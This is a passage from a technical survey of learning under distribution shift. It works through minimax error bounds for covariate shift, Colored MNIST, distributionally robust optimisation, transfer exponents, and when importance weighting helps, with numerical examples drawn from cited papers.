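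A similar example has a small $\lambda$ but a large $d$. The source spreads 99% of its mass evenly between 0 and 0.99 and puts the remaining 1% on the odd points above 0.99. Its labels are 1, except between 0.97 and 0.99, where they are 0. The target lies entirely on the even points above 0.99, and its labels are again all 0 or all 1. If they are all 1, the predictor that always predicts 1 errs on 2% of the source and never on the target. If they are all 0, the cutoff 0.97 errs on 1% of the source and never on the target. So $\lambda$ is at most 2% in both cases, but every learner has an expected error of at least 1/2 in one of them.

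These are identification limits, because even a learner that knew the source exactly would know nothing about the labels of the even points. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues remark that the phenomenon persists if the missing points have a very small source weight. This is true at any given sample size, but the limit is then a sampling limit, as with the rare scanner films. The distinction may matter little in practice, because two X-ray films are never identical and covariate shift alone does not link the label of one film to that of a similar one. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, a follow-up by Ben-David and Urner, shows that the required total sample size can grow without bound as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related.

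Assuming covariate shift is more useful when the source covers the target. Suppose the source is uniform between 0 and 1 with the same labels as before, including 1 for every input above 0.99, and the target is uniform between 0.99 and 1. ERM picks the cutoff 0.97, which errs on only 1% of the source but labels every target input 0. Reweighting, which gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target's inputs, labels them all 1. Under covariate shift, reweighting makes no errors on the target and ERM is always wrong. The reverse is true if the labels above 0.99 change to 0 at the target. The learner has the same data in both cases, so only an assumption about the shift can justify choosing one method over the other.

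Learning features that have the same distribution at source and target does not remove the need for such an assumption. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, construct a counterexample in which such features and a low source error do not ensure success on the target.

### Colored MNIST as a calculation

Colored MNIST, a common test of out-of-distribution generalisation, modifies the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The procedure, as Wang, Wu and Zhang describe it in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, gives the digits 0 to 4 a provisional label of 0 and the digits 5 to 9 a provisional label of 1. It flips each label with probability 0.25, then chooses a colour that matches the final label, except with probability $p$. Digit shape therefore predicts the final label 75% of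 the time. According to *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024), the original version has two training domains, with $p$ = 0.1 and $p$ = 0.2, and a test domain with $p$ = 0.9.

Suppose that both labels are equally common, that the predictor recognises every digit correctly, and that the learner knows the training distributions exactly. The predictor then has two clues, shape and colour, which are independent given the label.

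If $p$ can be anything between 0.1 and 0.2, the minimax error is 20%. A predictor that follows colour has error rate $p$, which is at most 20% in this range. No predictor can guarantee less, because following colour is optimal when $p=0.2$. At that value, it is best to follow both clues when they agree and colour when they disagree, since colour alone is right in $0.8\times0.25=20\%$ of all cases and shape alone in only $0.2\times0.75=15\%$.

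If $p$ can take any value between 0 and 1, the minimax error rises to 25%. A predictor that uses only shape has this error rate for every $p$. No predictor can do better at $p=0.5$, because colour then carries no information about the label.

If the meaning of shape may also reverse, so that shape predicts the label correctly either 75% or 25% of the time, the minimax error is 50%. With $p=0.5$ again, the two possible meanings of shape give two targets, and reversing all labels turns one into the other. Any predictor's error rates on the two therefore add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or higher. A coin flip achieves this bound because its error rate is 50% on every target.

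The corresponding limits for excess risk, measured against the best predictor for each target, are different for the smallest set:

| Allowed shifts | Minimax risk | Minimax excess risk | A rule that attains both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ between 0.1 and 0.2 | 20% | 0% | Follow colour |
| $p$ between 0 and 1 | 25% | 25% | Follow shape |
| $p$ between 0 and 1, and shape may reverse | 50% | 50% | Flip a coin |

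For the smallest set, the whole 20% is unavoidable noise, because following colour is the best strategy at every allowed $p$. For the middle set, the excess is largest at $p=0$ and $p=1$, where colour determines the label and the best predictor makes no errors. A fixed predictor's error rate is linear in $p$, so its error rate at 0.5 is the average of its error rates at 0 and 1. That average is at least 25%, so the error rate must be at least 25% at 0 or 1. When shape may reverse as well, we can consider two targets, one with $p=0$ and normal shape and the other with $p=1$ and reversed shape. Each target has a perfect predictor, but any single predictor's error rates on the two targets add up to 1.

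Because of the same linearity, excluding $p=0.5$ would not lower the 25% limit. If only $p=0.1$ and $p=0.9$ are possible, a predictor's two error rates average to its error rate at 0.5. A learner that knew the target had $p=0.9$ could reach 10% error by predicting the opposite of what colour suggests, but that rule has 90% error at $p=0.1$. Enlarging the set also does not always raise the limit. If $p$ ranges from 0.1 to $b$, the minimax error equals $b$ until $b=0.25$ and then stays at 25%, because the error of a learner that predicts from shape does not depend on $p$.

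### Reweighted versions of the source

Many shift sets contain all distributions near the source. One way to measure nearness uses the density ratio $dQ/dP$, the factor by which a case is more common in the target than in the source. An $f$-divergence ball contains every target with

$$D_f(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right]\le\rho,$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is training that minimises the largest loss over such a set. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, analyse it for these balls. The target may contain the source's cases in different proportions, and both inputs and labels can shift. It may not contain anything that has probability zero in the source, such as films from a scanner that no training hospital uses. The modeller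 chooses both $f$ and the radius $\rho$.

The size of the set is easiest to interpret if the only constraint is that no case becomes more than $1/\alpha$ times as common. The set then consists of all subpopulations that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the source. Suppose $\alpha=10\%$ and a predictor has an average error of 5%. Its mistakes and an equal number of correct predictions form a subpopulation that makes up 10% of the source, and the predictor is wrong on half of it. No allowed subpopulation is worse, since errors can become at most ten times as common. To guarantee an error of at most 5% on every subpopulation of this size, the average error would have to be at most 0.5%.

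Noisy labels can make a low robust risk impossible. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong, independently of the input. With $\alpha=10\%$, an allowed subpopulation can consist of all the wrongly labelled cases and, for each kind of input, an equal number of correctly labelled ones. Half the labels for each kind of input are then wrong, so no predictor can have a robust risk below 50%. If only the inputs could shift, the best predictor's error would remain 5% on every target. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that their formulation is more conservative than most domain-adaptation methods because it allows inputs and labels to shift together.

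The radius $\rho$ of a general ball is harder to interpret. For the $\chi^2$-divergence, with $f(t)=(t-1)^2/2$, an average error of $e$ can rise to $e+\sqrt{2\rho e(1-e)}$, provided this is at most 1. With $\rho=0.5$, a value that Duchi and Namkoong use in a simulation, an average error of 5% can rise to about 27%. With a radius of about 2.1, it can rise to 50%, the same as for the subpopulation set with $\alpha=10\%$.

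Duchi and Namkoong also ask how much data a learner needs to approach the smallest possible robust risk. They consider bounded losses and functions $f(t)$ that grow like $t^k$ with $k>1$. A smaller $k$ penalises large density ratios less and so gives a larger ball. The minimax excess of the robust risk over its smallest possible value is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

$$n^{-1/\max(2,\,k_*)},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

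DRO on the training sample attains this rate, and for some losses no learner can do better. For $k\ge2$, the rate is the usual $1/\sqrt n$, so halving the excess takes four times as many examples. For $k=1.5$, the rate is $n^{-1/3}$, and halving the excess takes eight times as many. For $k=1.25$, it takes 32 times as many.

The slower rates come from cases that are much rarer in the source than in the target. Duchi and Namkoong's proof uses a loss that is usually zero and occasionally large, but the scanner example from the previous section gives the same rate. If films from one scanner have source probability $p=1/n$, their target probability $q$ can be as high as a constant times $n^{-1/k_*}$ within the ball. The sample has about a 37% chance of containing no such film, so the earlier bound $\tfrac q2(1-p)^n$ is about $0.18\,q$. With $\rho=0.5$ and $n=1{,}000$, these films can make up about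 3.3% of the target for $k=2$ and 6% for $k=1.5$, which gives lower bounds of 0.6% and 1.1%.

These limits come from having a finite sample. Even with unlimited data, the smallest possible robust risk can be high, as with the noisy labels, where it is 50%. Duchi and Namkoong also show that, for a fixed problem that satisfies certain smoothness conditions, the learned parameters converge at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate, so the slower rates describe the worst problems rather than typical ones.

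Their experiments with digits suggest that DRO helps much more when the source contains some examples like those in the target. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits, with some replaced by typewritten ones, and tested them on typewritten digits. When 10% of the training digits were typewritten, DRO with $\rho=50$ reduced the error from ERM's 2.1% to 0.61%. Without any typewritten training digits, the errors were 16.78% for DRO and 17.35% for ERM, and DRO did worse on the digit 6 (38.39% against 35.63%). An $f$-divergence ball around a distribution of handwritten digits contains no distribution of typewritten ones, so DRO's guarantee did not cover this case.

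### Moved observations, mixtures and interventions

A Wasserstein ball includes targets with inputs that never occur in the source, because it limits how far observations move rather than how their frequencies change. It excludes targets in which a large share of the data has moved a long way. Labels can change too, and the chosen distance determines how many. If two different labels count as 1 unit apart and the ball limits the average movement, a radius of 0.05 lets 5% of the labels flip. The analyst has to choose a radius and a way to measure distance between observations, which is difficult for data such as images. According to Duchi and Namkoong, the extra flexibility also makes the optimisation harder, and tractable formulations exist only in restricted cases.

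When there are several training domains, the shift set can consist of all mixtures of them. The target can then combine the known hospitals in any proportions, but it cannot be a new hospital whose data match no such combination. The training domains fix this set, so it needs no radius. A predictor's risk on a mixture is the weighted average of its risks on the domains, so its robust risk is its highest risk on any training domain. In Colored MNIST, mixing the domains with $p=0.1$ and $p=0.2$ produces exactly the targets with $p$ between these values. The limit for this set is therefore 20%, and the benchmark's test domain, with $p=0.9$, is far outside the set.

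A shift set can also come from known transformations, such as small perturbations of an image. In Montasser and colleagues' setup, the user specifies a set $\mathcal{U}(x)$ containing every version of $x$ that may appear at test time, all with the same label. The limit depends on whether the learner knows all of $\mathcal{U}$. Montasser and colleagues construct a class in which a learner that knows $\mathcal{U}$ can succeed without any training examples. For every learner that knows only the transformations of its training inputs, and every sample size, some $\mathcal{U}$ makes the learner's expected robust risk at least 1/6.

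Causal shift sets specify which parts of the data-generating process may change. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025), the user draws a diagram of which variables influence which and lists, for each training domain, the variables whose mechanisms may differ from the target's. If a variable is listed for every training domain, its mechanism in the target can be arbitrary. Otherwise, it must match the mechanism in the domains where the variable isn't listed. The size of the set depends on the diagram and the lists rather than on a radius. In Kostin and colleagues' linear model, the practitioner must also supply a limit on the strength and direction of the shift. They note that earlier methods often set this limit in proportion to the shifts seen in training.

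An example from Jalaldoust and colleagues shows that a predictor can be robust without using the causes of the label. The label depends on ten causes and some noise, and a predictor that uses only the causes has an error of 20% in every domain. Another variable, $Z$, is an effect of the label that copies it with probability 0.9 and otherwise copies an unstable variable $W$. If this mechanism is the same in every domain, a predictor that returns $Z$ has an error of at most 10%, however $W$ and the causes shift. Its error was 4% in the reported target domain, where a predictor that used $W$ together with the causes had an error of 49%, up from 1% and 4% in the training domains.

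### Sets that are too large or too small

If a shift set is too large, the learner protects against targets that will not occur and does worse on the actual target. Suppose the actual target in Colored MNIST has $p=0.15$. A learner that allows only values between 0.1 and 0.2 follows colour and has an error of 15%. One that allows every $p$ follows shape and has an error of 25%. One that also allows the relation between shape and label to reverse can guess at random, which is minimax-optimal for its set but has an error of 50%.

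The loss from being cautious often grows gradually as the set of allowed shifts grows. Duchi and Namkoong estimate a single mean for a mixture of populations while protecting against subpopulations above a minimum size. As that minimum shrinks to zero, the estimate moves from the overall average to the point that minimises the largest distance to any population mean. If 90% of people belong to a population with mean 0 and 10% to one with mean 1, the estimate moves from 0.1 to 0.5. Its squared distance from the minority's mean falls from 0.81 to 0.25, but the average squared distance over everyone rises from 0.09 to 0.25. In an experiment on recognising 120 dog breeds, increasing the radius $\rho$ of the ball of allowed shifts improved accuracy on the breeds where ERM did worst up to $\rho=10$ and then reduced it. Duchi and Namkoong conjecture that the larger balls were too conservative.

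They consider the right choice of $f$ and $\rho$ an open question but suggest two practical methods. One is to split the training data into groups by label value and pick the settings with the best result on the worst group. The other is to tune on a small extra dataset from a group known to be difficult. Both worked well in simulations, though they moderately reduced average performance. However, the groups are only proxies for the real target, and the formal guarantee holds only inside the chosen ball.

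If the shift set is too small, the guarantee can be correct but not apply to the target. If the set contains only values of $p$ between 0.1 and 0.2, following colour is minimax-optimal, with a guaranteed error of at most 20%. On the benchmark's test domain, where $p=0.9$, following colour has an error of 90%, while following shape has an error of 25%. Kostin and colleagues describe a similar problem with adversarial training, which prepares a model for a chosen kind of perturbation. Earlier work found that adversarial training is about as robust as ordinary training when the perturbations at test time are of a different kind.

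## How much can labelled data from one distribution teach about another?

If covariate shift holds and the source covers every part of the target, enough source data will usually let a learner predict well on the target. The limits then come from having finite data, and the main question is how fast they shrink as the sample grows. In the noisy rare-region bound, this rate depends on the source and target probability mass of a single region. More general results combine all regions into one measure of how useful the source is for the target.

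### Source examples near each target input

Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, derive such a measure from a simple regression method. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the expected label is a Lipschitz function of the input, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ per unit. To predict at $x$, the method averages the labels of all training examples in the ball $B(x,h)$, which contains every input within distance $h$ of $x$. This ball holds about $nP(B(x,h))$ source examples, so label noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds about $\sigma^2/(nP(B(x,h)))$ to the squared error. Using neighbours in place of $x$ itself adds at most $L^2h^2$. Apart from the risk that some balls are empty, the expected squared error on the target is at most of order

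$$L^2h^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\Lambda_h(P,Q),\qquad \Lambda_h(P,Q)=\int\frac{1}{P(B(x,h))}\,dQ(x).$$

$\Lambda_h$ is the average, over points drawn from the target distribution, of one divided by the source probability of a small ball around the point. Pathak and colleagues call it a similarity measure, although it is larger when the two distributions are less similar.

The exponent $\alpha$ describes how quickly $\Lambda_h$ grows as the balls shrink. A pair has exponent $\alpha$ if $\Lambda_h\le Ch^{-\alpha}$ for some constant $C$ and all $h\le1$. When source and target are both uniform, a ball has mass of about $2h$, so $\alpha=1$. The two error terms balance when $h^2$ is of order $1/(nh^\alpha)$. This gives $h$ of order $n^{-1/(2+\alpha)}$ and a squared error of order

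$$n^{-2/(2+\alpha)}.$$

If we ignore all constants, the error with a million source examples is 0.0001 for $\alpha=1$ and about 0.004 for $\alpha=3$. Reaching 0.0001 with $\alpha=3$ would take ten billion examples. For rougher functions, whose values at points a distance $t$ apart differ by at most $Lt^\beta$ with $\beta\le1$, the rate is $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+\alpha)}$.

If no input is more than $b$ times as common in the target as in the source, $\alpha$ stays at 1, and $n$ source examples are as useful as about $n/b$ target examples, which is a loss of only a constant factor. The exponent can be larger only if some inputs are arbitrarily more common in the target than in the source. For example, if the target is uniform on $[0,1]$ and the source has density $4x^3$, then 10% of the target lies below 0.1 but only 0.01% of the source does, and $\alpha$ is 3. If the source and target are swapped,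 no input is more than four times as common in the target as in the source, so $\alpha$ is 1. A symmetric distance between the two distributions has the same value in both directions, so it cannot capture this difference.

Pathak and colleagues also prove that no learner can guarantee a better rate over all pairs with the same $\alpha\ge1$ and $C$. They divide the interval into blocks whose width is proportional to a small number $r$, and place the target only on the middle of each block, where the source is thin and has mass of order $r^\alpha$. On each middle part, the regression function either is zero or has a bump of height proportional to $r$. About $nr^\alpha$ source examples fall on each bump, which is too few to detect it reliably if $nr^\alpha\cdot r^2$ is small compared with the noise variance. The largest $r$ that satisfies this condition is of order $n^{-1/(2+\alpha)}$. Fano's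 inequality then shows that, for some choice of bumps, any learner gets a fixed share of them wrong and has a squared error of order $r^2$.

Only the regression function varies in this proof, so the bound holds even for a learner that knows both input distributions. However, the hard pair of distributions changes with the sample size, because the blocks narrow as $n$ grows. A fixed pair can be easier. With source density $4x^3$, a learner can use wide balls where the source is thin and narrow ones elsewhere. Balancing the two error terms separately at each $x$ gives an average error of order $n^{-1/2}$, which is 0.001 for a million examples, compared with 0.004 for a single width. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* reports that earlier work found such faster rates for least squares when the source follows a power law and the target is uniform. Its author,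 Petr Zamolodtchikov, argues that the classes of Pathak and colleagues hide these differences between pairs because they contain very irregular distributions.

Pathak and colleagues built on the transfer exponent from Kpotufe and Martinet's *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*. This is a number $\gamma$ such that $P(B(x,h))\ge Kh^\gamma Q(B(x,h))$ for some constant $K$ and every $x$ in the target. The exponent is set by the worst point, whereas $\Lambda_h$ averages over the target. Every pair with exponent $\gamma$ has $\alpha\le\gamma+1$, and no rate better than the one for $\alpha=\gamma+1$ is possible over the whole class of such pairs, but the average can be much smaller for a particular pair. For the source density $4x^3$, $\gamma$ is 3, which guarantees only the rate for $\alpha=4$, or an error of 0.01 at a million examples. Pathak and colleagues illustrate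 the gap with the density $2x$, for which they give rates of $n^{-1/2}$ from $\gamma$ and $n^{-2/3}$ from $\Lambda_h$. The faster rate holds only up to a logarithmic factor, because $\Lambda_h$ contains an extra logarithm in this borderline case.

### What target labels add

A few labelled examples from the target can be worth more than a large source sample. For Lipschitz functions, $\alpha\ge1$ and noise variance 1, Pathak and colleagues' upper and lower bounds agree on a rate of

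$$\big(n_P^{3/(2+\alpha)}+n_Q\big)^{-2/3},$$

where $n_P$ and $n_Q$ are the numbers of labelled source and target examples. With $\alpha=3$, a million source labels count for about 4,000 target labels. Adding 400 target labels to them would hardly help, but with 40,000 target labels the learner could almost do without the source. Kpotufe and Martinet found a similar range in classification, where target labels bring little benefit for some values of $\gamma$ and a dramatic improvement for others. They also show that a learner can request target labels only when these help, without knowing $\gamma$ in advance.

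These measures ignore any structure in the set of allowed predictors. A learner that fits a straight boundary may do well on inputs unlike any in the source. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, therefore define a transfer exponent relative to a class $\mathcal{F}$ of classifiers. Let $\mathcal{E}_P(f)$ and $\mathcal{E}_Q(f)$ be the excess risks of $f$ on source and target. Their exponent is the smallest $\rho$ for which some constant $C$ satisfies

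$$\mathcal{E}_Q(f)^\rho\le C\,\mathcal{E}_P(f)\qquad\text{for every } f\in\mathcal{F}.$$

With $\rho=2$ and $C=1$, a classifier with a source excess of 1% can have a target excess of 10%. To guarantee 1% on the target, the learner must reduce the source excess to 0.01%. A finite $\rho$ also implies that the best classifier for the source is among the best for the target.

Thresholds on a line show where the exponent comes from. Suppose the correct cutoff is 0, labels have no noise, and the target is uniform around 0. If the source density at a distance $t$ above the cutoff is proportional to $t^{\rho-1}$, a cutoff that is too high by $t$ causes an error of order $t$ on the target and $t^\rho$ on the source. When $\rho > 1$, the source has few examples near the correct cutoff, where they would be most informative.

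The exponent can be 1 even when no input occurs in both distributions. For example, suppose $\mathcal{F}$ contains all linear boundaries through the origin, and the source and target are uniform on two spheres of different sizes centred at the origin. Each boundary then has the same error on both distributions, although someone judging by density ratios would conclude that transfer is impossible.

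The divergence $d$ from the previous section can also be misleading. Suppose the source is uniform between 0 and 2, the target is uniform between 0 and 1, and the correct cutoff is 1/2. Then $d$ is 1/2, so Ben-David and colleagues' bound on target error never falls below 50%. But $\rho$ is 1, and the target error of source-only ERM falls roughly as $1/n$.

The exponent can also be below 1, which Hanneke and Kpotufe call super-transfer. This occurs when the source concentrates near the correct boundary. For noise-free thresholds with $\rho=1/2$, the target error falls as $1/n^2$ with source data but only as $1/n$ with target data.

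For $\rho\ge1$ and a class of VC dimension $v$, the best possible excess risk on the target is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\min\left\{\left(\frac{v}{n_P}\right)^{1/((2-\beta_P)\rho)},\ \left(\frac{v}{n_Q}\right)^{1/(2-\beta_Q)}\right\}.$$

$\beta_P$ and $\beta_Q$ lie between 0 and 1 and describe label noise at source and target. A value of 0 puts no restriction on the noise, and noise-free labels satisfy the condition with a value of 1. The lower bound requires both to be below 1 and a VC dimension of at least 9. It guarantees that for every learner, some source-target pair in the class gives an error of this order with probability at least 2%.

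With $\beta_P=\beta_Q=0$, the source-only error is of order $(v/n_P)^{1/(2\rho)}$. If we also ignore $v$, 100 million source labels have the following value:

| Transfer exponent $\rho$ | Equivalent number of target labels | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000,000 | 0.01% |
| 1.5 | about 215,000 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 3 | about 460 | 4.6% |

These figures also depend on the VC dimension $v$. For $\rho=2$, the source labels are worth $\sqrt{v\,n_P}$ target labels, so with $v=100$ they are worth 100,000 and the error is about 3%. If source labels are almost free of noise and target labels are not, each source label is worth nearly as much as a target label, even with $\rho=2$. Hanneke and Kpotufe give controlled laboratory data as an example of a cleaner source. When the noise is equal, the follow-up paper *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) gives the source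 an effective sample size of $n_P^{1/\rho}$.

### Choosing between source and target data

Because the rate is a minimum, having both samples is no better, up to constants, than having only the more useful one. A learner that knew which sample was more useful could ignore the other. Choosing by error on held-out target data can worsen the rate, since that error estimate is accurate only to order $1/\sqrt{n_Q}$. Hanneke and Kpotufe avoid this with a rule that considers all classifiers whose error on the target sample is not significantly above the lowest, and selects the one with the lowest error on the source sample. This rule attains the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors without knowing $\rho$ or the amount of noise.

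The same rates determine which labels to buy. With $\rho=2$ and unrestricted noise, an excess error of 1% takes on the order of $10{,}000\,v$ target labels or $100{,}000{,}000\,v$ source labels. Buying source labels alone is therefore cheaper only if each costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as a target label. Hanneke and Kpotufe also describe a purchasing procedure for when $\rho$ is unknown. It buys batches from both distributions, doubles the budget each round, and stops when either sample alone is enough to certify the desired error. Under some limits on label noise, and with plenty of unlabelled target inputs, the total cost is close to that of the cheaper option. Hanneke and Kpotufe regard their procedures as theoretical.

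If the best source classifier is not among the best for the target, $\rho$ is infinite. A learner with only source data is then left with an excess error equal to that classifier's excess risk on the target, which Hanneke and Kpotufe describe as necessary. With enough target labels, the learner can avoid this error.

A change in the labelling relation does not always cause such an error. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* (2019) studies the case where source and target label probabilities differ, but the more likely label at each input is the same. For instance, the source probabilities may be closer to 1/2, which makes each source label less informative. The relative signal exponent describes how much weaker the source's signal is. With an exponent of 2, two-dimensional inputs and Lipschitz label probabilities, $n_P$ source labels give an effective sample size of $n_P^{2/3}$.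 A million source labels are therefore equivalent to about 10,000 target labels.

### Lower bounds for small networks

The labelling relation can also shift through a change in a model's parameters. Mousavi Kalan, Fabian and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning*, study linear regression with $k$ outputs and one-hidden-layer networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. In the networks, the learner knows the weights of one layer and has to learn only those of the other. Source and target have different true weights, $W_S$ and $W_T$. The transfer distance measures the gap between these weights and gives more importance to directions in which the target's inputs vary more. For linear regression, its square equals the excess risk on the target of a learner that uses $W_S$.

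Let $\Delta$ be the largest transfer distance that the class allows, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance and $D$ roughly the number of unknown weights. For the linear model, every learner has a worst-case excess risk of at least

$$\begin{cases}\dfrac{\sigma^2D}{256\,n_Q} & \text{if }\Delta^2\ge\dfrac{\sigma^2D\ln2}{n_Q},\\[2ex]\dfrac{\Delta^2}{1000}+\dfrac{6}{1000}\,\dfrac{\sigma^2D}{r\,n_P+n_Q} & \text{if }\Delta^2<\dfrac{\sigma^2D}{2025\,(r\,n_P+n_Q)},\end{cases}$$

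where $r$ depends on how much the source inputs vary compared with the target inputs. Between these ranges, the bound is $\frac{\Delta^2}{100}\big(1-0.8\,n_Q\Delta^2/(\sigma^2D)\big)$. When the models are close, both kinds of data lower the bound. When they are far apart, only target data do. The proof uses Fano's inequality with many pairs of weight matrices.

The constants are far from tight. With unlimited source data and no target labels, a learner can determine $W_S$ but cannot identify the direction in which $W_T$ differs from it, so the exact minimax excess risk is $\Delta^2$, 100 times the bound.

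Mousavi Kalan and colleagues compare the bound with measured errors in simulations. When they added source data, the target error levelled off for a distant source and kept falling for a similar one. Adding target data helped in both cases. As the distance grew, the error rose quadratically and then levelled off, as the formula predicts. They compare only the shapes of the curves and give no numerical gap between the bound and the measured error.

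The gap between the bound and the true minimax risk can be very large. Their linear simulation has 200 inputs, 30 outputs, noise variance 1 and, in one experiment, 50 target examples. For the dissimilar pair, they report a distance of $\Delta = 116.7$ and the bound is 0.47. But 50 examples contain no information about the weights in 150 of the 200 input directions. If the difference between $W_S$ and $W_T$ can point in any direction, every learner has a worst-case excess risk of at least $\tfrac34\Delta^2$, or about 10,200, even if it knows $W_S$ exactly. The variances they give for the simulated weights imply even larger distances. As the distance increases, the bound levels off in this case, but the true minimax risk continues to grow.

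For networks with a known output layer, the bound also contains a factor that is zero whenever there are fewer outputs than hidden units. This factor is zero for the simulated network, which has 30 hidden units and one output. All of the network's output weights equal one, so swapping two hidden units changes the weight matrix but not the predictions. A distance between weights therefore cannot give a lower bound on the error, and the measured curves for this network do not test the theorem.

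An experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, provides some qualitative support. Mousavi Kalan and colleagues trained a network on cat breeds and tested it on other categories without using any of their labels. The estimated transfer distances were 11.6 for dog breeds, 12.4 for big cats, 13.5 for butterflies and 16.4 for planes. Errors increased with distance across the last three categories, but dog breeds were out of order, which they attribute to greater label noise. The evidence is weak because the experiment tested only four categories and one of them was an exception.

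### When source data need no reweighting

The reweighting in the previous section is also called importance weighting. The ideal weight is the density ratio $w(x)=dQ/dP$ of the input distributions, because it makes the expected weighted loss on the source equal to the expected loss on the target. Ge and colleagues show in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) that weighting is often unnecessary when a model has a fixed set of parameters and is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of the parameters gives the true distribution of the label for every input.

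In such a model, maximum likelihood chooses the parameters under which the observed labels are most probable. This is ERM with the negative log-probability as the loss. Using source data alone, its excess loss on the target is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_Q\,\mathcal{I}_P^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

where $\mathcal{I}_P$ and $\mathcal{I}_Q$ are the Fisher information matrices at source and target. The matrix $\mathcal{I}_Q$ measures how much the target loss increases when a parameter is slightly wrong, and $\mathcal{I}_P^{-1}/n$ is approximately the uncertainty left by the source sample. Ge and colleagues prove a matching minimax lower bound, so in this setting no algorithm can improve on maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor.

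For example, suppose a linear regression has two independent inputs, both with variance 1 in the target but with variances of 1 and 0.01 in the source. The trace is $1+100=101$, compared with 2 without shift. With noise variance 1 and 10,000 examples, the excess squared error is about 0.01 instead of 0.0002. If the second input never varied in the source, $\mathcal{I}_P$ would have no inverse, and no number of examples would determine that input's coefficient.

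Maximum likelihood also works when density ratios are unbounded. Suppose a linear model has one input, which is normal with mean 0 and has variance 1 under the source and 4 under the target. The trace is 4, so the shift multiplies the excess risk by 4. The density ratio is $\tfrac12e^{3x^2/8}$, which has infinite variance under the source. Importance weighting would therefore let a few extreme examples dominate the estimate, even though the unweighted fit is already optimal up to a constant.

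The conclusion changes when the model is misspecified. Suppose the true relation is $y=x^2$, the model is a straight line with normal noise, and the inputs are uniform between 0 and 2 in the source and between 1 and 2 in the target. Maximum likelihood approaches the best line for the whole source, $2x-\tfrac23$, while the best line for the target is $3x-\tfrac{13}{6}$. The source line has an excess mean squared error of $1/12$ on the target, and more source data do not reduce it. Importance weighting gives source examples below 1 a weight of zero and the others a weight of 2, so its fit approaches the best target line. The excess error therefore comes from maximum likelihood rather than from a limit on what the source data can identify. But computing the weights requires knowing how the target's inputs are distributed, and maximum likelihood needs no information about the target.

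Ge and colleagues prove a general upper bound for weighted maximum likelihood that holds even when the model is misspecified, provided the density ratio is bounded. When the model is correct, they find that weighted maximum likelihood needs more data than the unweighted version.

### Kernel regression and very uneven sources

Ma, Pathak and Wainwright study a much richer class of functions in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022). Their predictors belong to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a set of functions with a norm that measures how complicated each function is. Kernel ridge regression minimises the average squared error on the training data plus a penalty, which is a multiple of the squared norm. If the density ratio never exceeds $b$, this method is minimax-optimal up to a logarithmic factor for many such spaces. The learner has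 to adjust the size of the multiple to $b$ but doesn't need to know the density ratio at each point.

ERM without the penalty is strictly worse in this setting, even over a function class with bounded norm. This does not contradict the result on maximum likelihood, which concerns models with a fixed number of parameters. In a very rich class, many functions fit the source almost equally well but differ more on the target, so the choice among them matters.

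Ma, Pathak and Wainwright also allow unbounded density ratios, provided that $w^2$ has a finite average under the source. For a uniform target, a source density proportional to $\sqrt{x}$ meets this condition, while the density $2x$ does not. Their method here weights each example by its density ratio but caps very large weights. The cap adds a small bias but prevents a few examples from dominating the fit. Its error is again minimax-optimal up to logarithmic factors. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) extends the kernel results from squared loss to a general family of losses.

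Earlier analyses assumed that the density ratios used as weights were known, but in practice a learner has to estimate them. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) does this with unlabelled inputs, first estimating the ratio of the target density to the density of a mixture of source and target. In an equal mixture, this relative ratio is at most 2, even where the source density is close to zero. The method then caps the estimate and converts it into an ordinary density ratio. The weighted regression achieves near-optimal rates for a range of smoothness levels if the number of unlabelled inputs grows as a power of the number of labelled examples, and a higher power widens the range.

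*A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* allows unbounded inputs, for which both $\alpha$ and Kpotufe and Martinet's $\gamma$ become infinite. It replaces them with the transfer function $\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}[p(X)^{-g}]$, where $p$ is the source density. The integrability index, written $g_P$ here, is the supremum of the powers $g$ for which this average is finite. A small index means that much of the target lies where the source density is low. For Lipschitz functions of one input, the source-only error is of order $n_P^{-\min(g_P,\,2/3)}$, up to logarithmic factors and arbitrarily small changes in the exponent. The target has its own index, $g_Q$, defined with the target density in place of $p$, because a learner sees few examples in the tails even without shift.

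Combining the two samples can then improve the rate, unlike in Hanneke and Kpotufe's setting. Suppose the inputs start at 1, the target density is proportional to $x^{-2}$ and the source density to $x^{-1.25}$. The source has many more extreme inputs, and the indices are $g_P=0.8$ and $g_Q=0.5$. A million source examples alone give an error of order $10^{-4}$, as do 100 million target examples alone. A learner that uses both can rely on target data for common inputs and on source data for extreme ones. Its error is of order

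$$n_P^{-4/9}\,n_Q^{-2/9}\approx 3.6\times10^{-5},$$

again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A nearest-neighbour method that adapts to the local number of examples achieves this without knowing the indices, and the lower bound has the same exponents.

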